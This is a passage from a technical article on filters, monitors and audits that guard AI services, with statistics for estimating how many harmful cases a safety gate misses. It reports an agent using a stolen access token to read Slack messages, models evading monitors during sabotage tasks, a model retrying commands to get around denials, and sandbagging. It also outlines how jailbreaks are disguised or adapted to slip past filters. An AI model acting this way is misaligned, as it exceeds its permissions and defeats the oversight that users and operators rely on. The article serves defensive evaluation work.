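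Nearly every attack method could be detected by at least one of the six filters. One of them, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt, so its detections don't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts, but the finding doesn't depend on it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, let through at most 9% of attempts for any combination of method and model, while flagging 14% of harmless prompts.

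The table shows two of the methods used against GPT-4o. TAP uses a language model to search for a wording that works, and CodeChameleon hides the request in a programming task that includes a function for decoding it.

| Filter | TAP attempts that passed | CodeChameleon attempts that passed | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 35% | 41% | 5% | 0.46 |
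| LlamaGuard | 28% | 13% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 63% | 0% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 21% | 100% | 12% | 40.67 |
| o3 | 2% | 2% | 14% | 7.22 |

LlamaGuard and InjecGuard would complement each other well. If a flag from either were enough, at most 28% of TAP attempts and no CodeChameleon attempts would go unflagged. The pair would flag between 6% and 12% of the harmless prompts and take less than a tenth of a second. But the harmless prompts were plain requests, so they don't show how often InjecGuard would flag a programmer's ordinary code.

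False alarms build up as an operator adds filters. The five filters other than PromptGuard would together flag between 14% and 43% of the harmless prompts, or about 37% if their errors were independent. Ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer alarms, since these prompts were on sensitive topics. Refusing every prompt that any filter flagged would still turn away many legitimate users, and escalating those prompts would give the second stage much more to process.

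The figures describe older models, and they include attempts that would have failed anyway because the model refused. A few also can't be right. For one attack on the Mistral model, PromptGuard is reported as flagging every prompt but letting 57% of attempts pass.

None of these attacks targeted the filters, so Xin and colleagues changed TAP to keep searching until the reply also got past OpenAI's moderation tool. TAP's success rate against Mistral rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of search rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The filter thus stopped few of the attacks adapted to evade it. An attacker would have more trouble with several gates that make different errors, but Xin and colleagues adapted their attack to only one filter.

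### Repeated checks over a long exchange

A system can also run the same gate again on every message, reply or action. If each check has an independent chance *r* of catching a harmful exchange, the probability that at least one of *n* checks will catch it is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 0.5, ten checks would catch 99.9% of harmful exchanges.

Now suppose a disguise hides 20 of every 100 harmful exchanges from the gate, and each check catches half of the other 80. One check catches 40 exchanges, three catch 70, and ten catch almost 80. More checks can't raise the total above 80, because the gate misses the disguised 20 every time, but false alarms keep accumulating, as they do over an agent's long session.

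A second check helps most when there is new text to read, such as the model's reply. When Xin and colleagues used the CodeChameleon attack on GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10% of the prompts but 59% of the replies. Gradual attacks also have to become explicit at some point. In the same study, only 4% of attempts using Crescendo, a method that starts with innocent questions and slowly escalates, got past LlamaGuard. But about 22% got past OpenAI's tool, and Google DeepMind's probe missed 26% of gradual attacks in the tests described earlier, so the share of attacks caught depends heavily on the gate.

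Sometimes no single conversation contains enough evidence of a threat. OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes people who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. A gate that judges each conversation separately could correctly pass every step. OpenAI's safety context safeguard combines warning signs from different conversations, and OpenAI has tested Astra with it on difficult cases involving self-harm and violence. This kind of safeguard requires keeping information about users for longer, and it can't connect conversations unless they can be identified as the same person's.

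### Review after the event

An asynchronous monitor can be slow because it doesn't hold up the exchange, but it may find a problem too late. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a text service that, by default, holds back each chunk of a reply until a filter has checked it. With the asynchronous option, the user receives the text immediately, and the filter is guaranteed to report a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. That is roughly 150 to 200 words, which could be enough for a short set of dangerous instructions.

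For Astra, OpenAI runs an asynchronous monitor that looks for misalignment, meaning actions the user did not intend, such as destructive changes or unauthorized data transfers. It covers tool use in Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for developers. The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. OpenAI describes no gate that decides when the monitor runs, and says it uses a significant amount of compute. If the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then review what happened and resume.

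In an OpenAI test that simulated real coding tasks, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages, which nobody had explicitly allowed. Such a monitor might catch this and stop the session to prevent further access, but Astra would already have read the messages. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misaligned behavior and that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes".

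Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't run the monitor on Astra in Chat Completions, an older interface, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In the Responses API, some requests have no lasting identifier linking them to earlier ones. The monitor still reads these requests and can send the customer an alert, but it can't assemble them into a full session or pause the conversation automatically. An agent that did something harmful in ten separate steps might therefore be harder to detect and would be harder to stop.

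A capable model might also hide what it is doing. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Monitors that read actions as well as the chain of thought are harder to evade, because deleting a database is incriminating whatever the model wrote beforehand. Deliberately poor work, however, is much harder to tell apart from an honest mistake.

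Account-level review looks for patterns over days or weeks. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a certain level of risk to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, or ban it. Microsoft considers how often a customer's traffic contains harmful content and how severe that content is, and authorized employees may examine flagged material.

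Account review works well against persistent attackers whom the gate catches some of the time. Suppose an operator reviews any account with at least three flags, and someone makes ten harmful requests. If the gate has a 50% chance of flagging each request, independently of the others, the account has about a 95% chance of being reviewed. A disguise that lowers the chance of each flag to 10% reduces the chance of review to about 7%, and a disguise that always works reduces it to zero. The attacker can also spread requests over several accounts. Account review therefore catches few of the requests that a reliable disguise gets past the gate, unless it also uses signals other than the gate's flags.

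### What happens when the gate breaks

A gate can also fail by returning no result. The operator then has to choose whether to let the case through (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, fails open. Microsoft says that if the content filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response includes the usual success code and an error message indicating that the content was not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message, because an application that checks only the success code would treat the unfiltered reply as filtered.

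If a gate with recall *r* fails open and is unavailable for a share *d* of harmful requests, its effective recall is (1 − *d*) × *r*. A brief random outage matters little. With *r* at 95% and *d* at 0.1%, effective recall is 94.9%. The loss could be much larger if attackers learned how to cause timeouts, perhaps with very long inputs, or exploited an outage they noticed.

Claude Code fails closed when its classifier returns no verdict, which avoids these misses but interrupts legitimate work. If auto mode isn't available to a session, Claude Code starts in manual mode and asks the user for approval. This keeps a check in place, but a weak one if the user approves nearly every request.

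An operator could instead send everything to the second stage while the gate is down. This preserves the safety analysis, but if the gate normally escalates 5% of traffic, the second stage would have to process 20 times its usual traffic. It would need a lot of spare capacity or have to delay some requests. For short outages, restricting only the riskiest features may be more practical.

Agents can try again after a review stops them. In Codex, a reviewing agent can replace the person who approves actions outside the working agent's sandbox, the restricted environment it works in. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the system reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the working agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. After a denial, it tells the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to use a workaround to get the same result.

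Repeated reviews of one action can make a system less safe, because a single mistaken approval lets the action through. If a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of blocking a dangerous action each time, an agent that tries three times has a 27% chance of getting it approved. Codex therefore interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews. In OpenAI's tests, Astra never tried to get around a denial, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command.

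Auto-review checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so it never examines harmful changes made inside the sandbox. The asynchronous monitor can still catch those changes, which is a good reason to run both.

### A model that refuses without a monitor

The main model processes every request, including those that the gate lets through or never receives because of an outage. If the model has learned to refuse dangerous requests, it gives missed cases a second look without a separate monitor. The main drawbacks are the training required and the refusal of some legitimate requests.

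OpenAI tested its models with the production safeguards turned off, using prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. These are the shares of attacks that each model refused:

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

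The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. On a less adversarial set of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time and Astra 99.8%. Still, half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra probably did more than memorize attacks. In a separate test by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra with safeguards on refused only 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused.

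A model that refuses 97% of jailbreaks would answer three of every 100 that a cascade missed, if their errors were independent. But a disguise that gets a jailbreak past the cascade may also get it past the model, so the real number is probably higher. Even at a refusal rate of 97.3%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

Refusal training offers less protection when the model is the source of the danger. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may find nothing to refuse, and a deceptive one may deliberately not refuse. OpenAI still treats the model's alignment as its main protection against such behavior and monitoring as an additional layer. A monitor can flag an action that the model judged acceptable, but only if the action reaches the monitor and leaves enough evidence.

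## Measuring the gate's miss rate

Operators can't calculate a gate's miss rate from ordinary logs, because the second stage gives verdicts only on the cases the gate sends it. Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only to patients with abnormal results, so nobody learns how many of the other patients are ill. If researchers calculate recall only from patients who had a biopsy, the result is too high. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this error, called verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

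Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in five. The scan therefore catches 50 of the 55 cancers that biopsies found, or 91%.

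In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction that extends the biopsy results to the patients who had no biopsy. For a gate, it is

*R* = *N*₁ × *p*₁ ÷ (*N*₁ × *p*₁ + *N*₀ × *p*₀)

*N*₁ is the number of cases the gate escalates, and *p*₁ is the share of checked escalated cases that are harmful. *N*₀ and *p*₀ are the same figures for the cases the gate passes. In the cancer example, patients with abnormal scans have about 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers and those with normal scans have about 400 × 5/40 = 50, so the scan's corrected recall is only 57%.

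The correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, harmful ones are as likely to be checked as harmless ones. Relying on user reports would violate this assumption because people who obtain forbidden instructions rarely report it, so the estimate of *p*₀ would be too low. Checking only suspicious accounts would make the estimate too high. Choosing cases at random satisfies the assumption.

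Even a valid correction is unstable when the checks find few misses. The corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. An operator who never checks passed cases cannot estimate *p*₀, and treating those cases as harmless means assuming perfect recall.

### Starting with known harmful cases

The easiest test uses cases the operator already knows are harmful. These can come from red-teaming, past incidents, or planted tests, in which staff send harmful requests through the live product. Planted tests can also expose configuration errors like those UK AISI found in OpenAI's product.

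Small test sets give wide intervals. If a gate misses a share *m* of *n* cases, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(*m* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. For the nine misses in 52 from Claude Code's auto mode, *m* is 17.3% and the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias in how the cases were found. Anthropic says its set is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. The set therefore omits oversteps that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognize, the true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

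Planted tests can be much larger. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode allowed 116 of 1,053 planted commands, a miss rate of 11% with an interval of about 9% to 13%. The interval applies only to plainly dangerous commands like those in the experiment, and it is too narrow if many of the planted commands were variations on a few ideas. Anthropic similarly warns against taking the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks as the rate on real traffic.

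### Setting a threshold with a bounded miss rate

An operator can also use known harmful cases to choose the gate's threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that limits the expected error without assuming anything about the shape of the data. For a gate, the operator scores *n* harmful cases that played no part in training and picks the highest threshold at which the number of misses, *k*, satisfies

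(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the highest acceptable miss rate. The extra 1 on top counts the next, unseen case as a miss, which is the worst possibility. With 999 harmful cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss up to 49. With only 52 cases it may miss one. With fewer than 19, even a perfect score isn't enough, and the gate has to escalate everything. The method also requires that lowering the threshold never turns a catch into a miss, which is true of a single score with a single cutoff.

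The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so the miss rate at any one threshold can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines polyps in medical images, with a limit of 10% on the share of each polyp missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

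An operator who wants more assurance about a particular gate can calculate an upper confidence bound on its miss rate. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, do this for language models that answer only "block" or "allow" and so have no score to adjust. They generate many candidate prompts, test them on separate data, and keep only those whose upper bound is below the target. From these, they choose the prompt that lets through the largest share of harmless traffic.

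Choosing among many candidate prompts requires a stricter test, because one may do well by luck. If a single prompt misses five of 300 attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3.5%. If that prompt is one of 20 candidates, the simplest correction raises the bound to about 5%. The prompts that Jawad and colleagues selected stayed within their targets on new test data from four datasets, which covered prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information.

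*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a total error limit among the stages of a cascade. It measures each stage's errors as a share of all queries, so the stages' error rates can be added together. The same approach works for safety if each stage's misses are measured as a share of all harmful cases. An operator with a 10% limit on misses could allow 4% at the gate and 6% at the second stage, then see which stage exceeds its limit. The paper's reported experiments used a limit of 45% wrong answers, so they show little about the strict limits that severe harms would need.

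All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. This assumption, called exchangeability, means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their statistics. Attackers break it when they invent a new disguise. Suppose a gate misses 5% of familiar attacks, and a fifth of attackers switch to a disguise that it misses 80% of the time. The same gate now misses 20% of attacks overall.

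The guarantees fail easily in experiments. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) set limits on one dataset and applied them to another, and the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier that sorted prompts by type of risk was right 78.5% of the time on ordinary prompts but 59.1% of the time on adversarial ones.

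Some newer methods adjust as results come in. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested one on 16 sets of medical and math questions arranged in adversarial orders. The new method never exceeded its limit, while standard conformal risk control exceeded it in four sets. But the new method never acted in nine of the 16, and it relied on an automatic check of whether answers were correct. A gate gets no such feedback on the cases it passes unless the operator arranges it.

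### Checking a random sample of passed traffic

To find misses of unknown kinds, the operator has to examine some of the traffic the gate passed. The simplest way is random escalation, which sends a small random sample of passed cases to the second stage as if the gate had flagged them. In Anthropic's probe-first system, which escalates 5.5% of exchanges, escalating a random 1% of the rest would increase the second stage's work by about 17%.

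If the second stage is the only grader, the operator learns how many of the gate's misses the second stage would have caught. That is the right figure for comparing the safety of using the gate with that of running the second stage on everything. It is lower than the total number of misses because the second stage would also miss some of the harmful cases.

Suppose a gate has escalated 100 harmful cases in a month and passed 10 million cases. Reviewers examine a random 100,000 of the passed cases and find nothing harmful. This can't show that the gate missed nothing. If a share *p* of the passed cases is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is about *e*^(−*np*). That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

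Here the limit is 3 in 100,000, or 300 misses among 10 million cases. The gate may have caught only 100 of 400 harmful cases, a recall of 25%. If reviewers had found one harmful case, the best estimate would be 100 misses and a recall of 50%, but the 95% interval for recall would run from about 15% to 98%.

Showing a higher recall takes a much larger clean sample:

| Recall to show | Most misses allowed | Clean sample needed |
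|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 100 | 300,000 |
| 80% | 25 | 1.2 million |
| 95% | About 5 | About 5.7 million |

The last figure is more than half of the traffic, and the rule of three overstates the required sample size when the sample is such a large share of the total. An exact calculation for this month alone gives about 3.9 million. The random audit needs such a large sample because almost everything in it is harmless. In a test made up only of known harmful cases, 60 cases with no misses would be enough to show 95% recall on attacks of that kind.

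Better gates are harder to check, because there are fewer misses to find. *The Verification Tax* (2026) similarly concludes that "better models are harder to audit" when the audit tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Lawyers already run audits of this kind. In electronic discovery, a party to a lawsuit uses search terms or software to find the documents it must hand over. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents the search left out. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size* reports that elusion tests are joining or even replacing other validation methods, partly because relevant documents are often so rare that estimating recall directly takes too much reviewing.

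Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute over neck-worn cooling fans in which the parties agreed to such a test. According to the decision published by FindLaw, the search had left out 590,706 documents. Reviewers read 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones. That rate suggests about 490 relevant documents among all those left out, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 1,800.

Sampling only the discarded pile can also make recall look too high, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked relevant and those they marked irrelevant. In the gate example, if only 80 of the 100 supposed catches were harmful and the gate missed 100 harmful cases, recall would be 44%, not 50%. An audit of the whole cascade also has to sample cases that the second stage cleared.

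### Sampling more where misses are likely

A random sample spends most of its budget on cases that are very unlikely to be harmful. Stratified sampling uses the gate's scores to spend it better. The operator divides the passed cases into groups, or strata, by score and takes a random sample from each. If stratum *h* contains *N*ₕ cases and reviewers find *m*ₕ harmful ones among *n*ₕ sampled, the estimated total number of misses is

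*M* = Σ *N*ₕ × *m*ₕ ÷ *n*ₕ

With *p*ₕ standing for *m*ₕ/*n*ₕ, the estimated variance is

Var(*M*) = Σ *N*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) ÷ *n*ₕ

Suppose the 10 million passed cases include 100 misses, most of them with scores just under the threshold. The reviewers can still examine only 100,000 cases:

| Gate score | Passed cases | Misses among them | Cases sampled | Misses expected in the sample |
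|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 60 | 14,000 | 8.4 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| Lowest | 9,000,000 | 10 | 56,000 | 0.06 |

On average, this sample gives the correct total of 100, with a standard error of about 53. A simple random sample of the same size has a standard error of about 100 and would need about 340,000 cases to match that precision. The allocation in the table is nearly the best possible for these numbers, even though more than half of the sample comes from the lowest stratum. That stratum is so large that even a tiny miss rate could add a lot to the total.

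Sampling the lowest stratum is worthwhile even though 56,000 reviews will probably find nothing there, because a well-disguised attack is the kind of case that gets a very low score. If the operator samples only the upper strata, the audit can find only the misses that scored just below the gate's threshold.

The variance formula can also mislead when reviewers find no misses in the lowest stratum, because it then assigns that stratum no uncertainty. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/56,000, or about 480 misses among 9 million cases. Even if the estimates for the other strata were exactly right, recall could be as low as 15%. Stratification therefore improves the recall estimate more than it raises the minimum recall that can be guaranteed. A second detector that uses different evidence can help by moving some disguised attacks out of the lowest stratum.

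Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this method on about 1.7 million news comments with known labels. They built a simple filter that removed comments containing certain words. It classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. The best stratified design needed up to 50% fewer labels than random sampling to estimate what the filter had missed.

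They recommend strata of equal size and a small pilot sample from each to decide where more labels would help most. A poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people label the samples correctly. Of the comments that the filter passed, 4.1% were toxic, but harmful cases may be thousands of times rarer in a chatbot's traffic, so a small pilot sample there would usually find none.

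Pinterest runs a similar audit every day to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a sampling weight of

*w* = *C* × (*s* + *ε*)

where *C* is the number of views, *s* is a risk score, and *ε* is a small constant that gives every item some chance of selection. In the estimate, each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to that chance. A violation with a one in 50,000 chance of selection therefore stands for 50,000 items.

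Using the score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, weighting by the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. But weighting by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was when weighting by the score. This is because an occasional low-scoring violation then has a very large effect on the result. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score less accurate, the estimates stayed nearly unbiased but became up to 63% less precise.

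Social media companies turned to this kind of measurement because counts of removed content leave out what moderation missed. Facebook (2021) said that, of the hate speech it removed, it found more than 97% before users reported it. The company acknowledged that this figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence, estimated from what people see, its most important measure.

### Correcting for the graders' errors

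The calculations so far assume that graders never make mistakes. Suppose a language model grades the sample of 100,000 and has a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000. It will raise about 100 false alarms even if the sample contains nothing harmful. An operator who counted those flags as misses would estimate 10,000 misses in 10 million cases and a recall of 1%.

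*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula. In this case it is

*p* = (*o* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

where *p* is the true share of harmful cases, *o* is the share that the grader flags, *f* is its false-positive rate and *r* is its recall. If the grader flags 110 of 100,000 cases, with *f* at 0.1% and *r* at 90%, the corrected figure is about 11 harmful cases in the sample, or 1,100 misses in all.

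That result depends on knowing *f* very precisely. If the operator estimated *f* from 10 false alarms on 10,000 harmless cases, its 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the number of misses could be from zero to about 6,900. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when *r* − *f* is small, because the formula divides by that difference.

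The problem is worst when harmful cases are rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a language model to find pregnancies in police crash reports. It warns that at a prevalence near one in 1,000, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. It therefore corrected the count only for reports that a keyword search had already selected, about 78% of which were real cases. An operator could similarly correct the strata with the most misses and use another method for the rest.

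For the lowest stratum, having people review every flag is usually better than correcting the total by formula. Reviewing 100 flagged cases is manageable, and careful review removes nearly all the false alarms. The grader's recall still matters. If it finds 90% of harmful cases, a clean sample of 100,000 counts as only 90,000, and the limit rises from 300 misses to about 333. The grader may also miss most of the attacks that the gate misses, particularly if both come from the same model family. Its recall on ordinary harmful cases would then make the audit look stronger than it is.

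Language models have made large audits more affordable. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day and costs about 95% less per label than human review. At that rate, grading 5.7 million cases would take less than six days. If the model's specificity were 99.9%, people would still have to review about 5,700 false alarms. Meta is also starting to use AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

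At Pinterest, people check the model's grades on a random subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample, and experts grade a reference set that the company updates regularly. At very low prevalence, the model's errors tend to push the estimate up, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until someone has checked it. The system grades the same items again, and experts review the ones that affect the estimate most.

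### Estimating misses from two detectors

Capture–recapture offers another estimate without a large random sample. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For a gate, the two catches are the harmful cases found by two detectors that both read all the traffic. If the first finds *n*₁ cases, the second finds *n*₂ and both find *m*, Chapman's version of the formula estimates the total as

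*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

Suppose a gate finds 100 harmful cases, another detector finds 80, and 60 cases appear in both sets. The formula gives an estimated total of about 133 harmful cases. Together the gate and the detector found 120 different cases, so both missed about 13. The gate found 100 of the estimated 133, so its recall is about 75%.

This works only if the detectors' errors are independent. Suppose another 50 harmful cases are disguised in a way that fools both detectors. The counts of 100, 80 and 60 stay the same, so the estimate is still 133, but the true total is 183 and the gate's recall is 55%. The method therefore overestimates recall when the detectors tend to catch and miss the same cases.

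The estimated total can instead be too high when each detector tends to find what the other misses. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier study that counted citations in a mathematical proof by searching for labels and for names. An author needs to use only one of these, so just 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. This small overlap inflated the estimate.

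Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on a related problem, estimating how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from every log. In the main live test, components that forwarded the logs actually stopped and restarted. The 95% interval included the true count in 269 of the 277 runs that passed integrity checks. This result depended on a record of the system's final state, a different kind of evidence from the logs. With two similar logs and no such record, the interval included the true count in only 10 of the same 277 runs.

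The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose the actions that the final-state record couldn't show. The interval barely widened, but it included the true count only 18.7% of the time. For a gate, capture–recapture is therefore most useful as a quick check between random audits. A high estimate of misses is a good reason to investigate, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the gate works.

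### An audit protocol

These methods cover different weaknesses, so a good audit would combine them. For a service that passes 10 million cases a month, it could work like this:

1. **Choose the unit of analysis.** For a chatbot, one case could be an exchange together with the earlier conversation. For an agent, it could be an action together with the session so far. The audit should include actions that fixed rules allow without calling the gate, along with anything that passed during an outage. The operator should also compare an agent's logs with what actually changed on the system, since nobody can sample an action that no log recorded. Recording the account behind each case helps distinguish 100 attackers from one person trying 100 times.

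2. **Draw a stratified random sample.** The operator divides passed cases by the gate's score and by the score of a second detector that uses different evidence. About 100,000 cases a month would be 1% of the passed traffic, with at least half from the lowest stratum. The system should select cases automatically and record each one's chance of selection, so that staff can't choose cases that look interesting.

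3. **Use independent graders.** A language model from a different developer can grade the whole sample without seeing the gate's scores. Two people then review each flagged case, and a third settles disagreements. To measure the graders' recall, the operator mixes in known harmful cases, including new disguises, and has people check some unflagged cases too. Many of the sampled conversations will be private and innocent, so access should be limited and the results should feed only into the measurement, except where a serious threat requires action.

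4. **Test known attacks separately.** Each month, staff send planted cases through the live product. Each quarter, outside testers build a new set of attacks that the gate's developers haven't seen. The operator should report these results apart from the random audit, because they answer a different question.

5. **Combine results over time.** With a constant 1% random sample of each month's passed traffic and no harmful cases found, the upper limit is about 300 misses however many months the sample covers. If the gate catches 100 harmful cases a month, a clean year would show that it caught at least 1,200 of 1,500, or 80%. That is an average, so it could hide a bad month. A stratified sample checks the lowest stratum less often than 1%, so its limit there would be higher.

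6. **Test again when something important changes.** Triggers should include a new model, a retrained gate, a different threshold, a new product feature, a public jailbreak, and any confirmed miss in the lowest stratum. A sudden change in the distribution of scores is another good reason. The share of traffic the gate flags isn't a reliable alarm, because new attacks that it misses don't change the number of flags.

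7. **Publish enough for outsiders to check the result.** A report should give the number of passed, sampled and harmful cases in each stratum, the confidence interval for recall, the graders' error rates, the definition of harm, and the dates covered. It should also list any traffic that the audit left out. The operator can withhold exact thresholds and successful disguises, which would help attackers.

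In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) show how automatic monitoring could help with the sixth step. They trained probes to estimate when a safety classifier's verdict is wrong, then raised an alarm when likely errors became more common. In 100 simulated runs with 10 types of harmful content that the probes hadn't seen in training, the alarm went off every time. After an alarm, checking new cases and retraining the probes restored performance in 79 of the 100 runs within a limited labeling budget. But the new content had typically reached 11.5% of traffic before the first alarm. Requests for help with weapons would probably never become that common, so an operator would still need the random sample and regular red-teaming.

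A gate's report should state what the audit left out, because no calculation can recover it later. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) describes a monitor that returns "cannot determine" when it has no observations of a required group, and warns that the monitor can't detect selection bias that the operator hasn't declared. The report should likewise give recall as "cannot determine" for languages, products or kinds of attack that the sample didn't cover, instead of including them in an overall recall figure.
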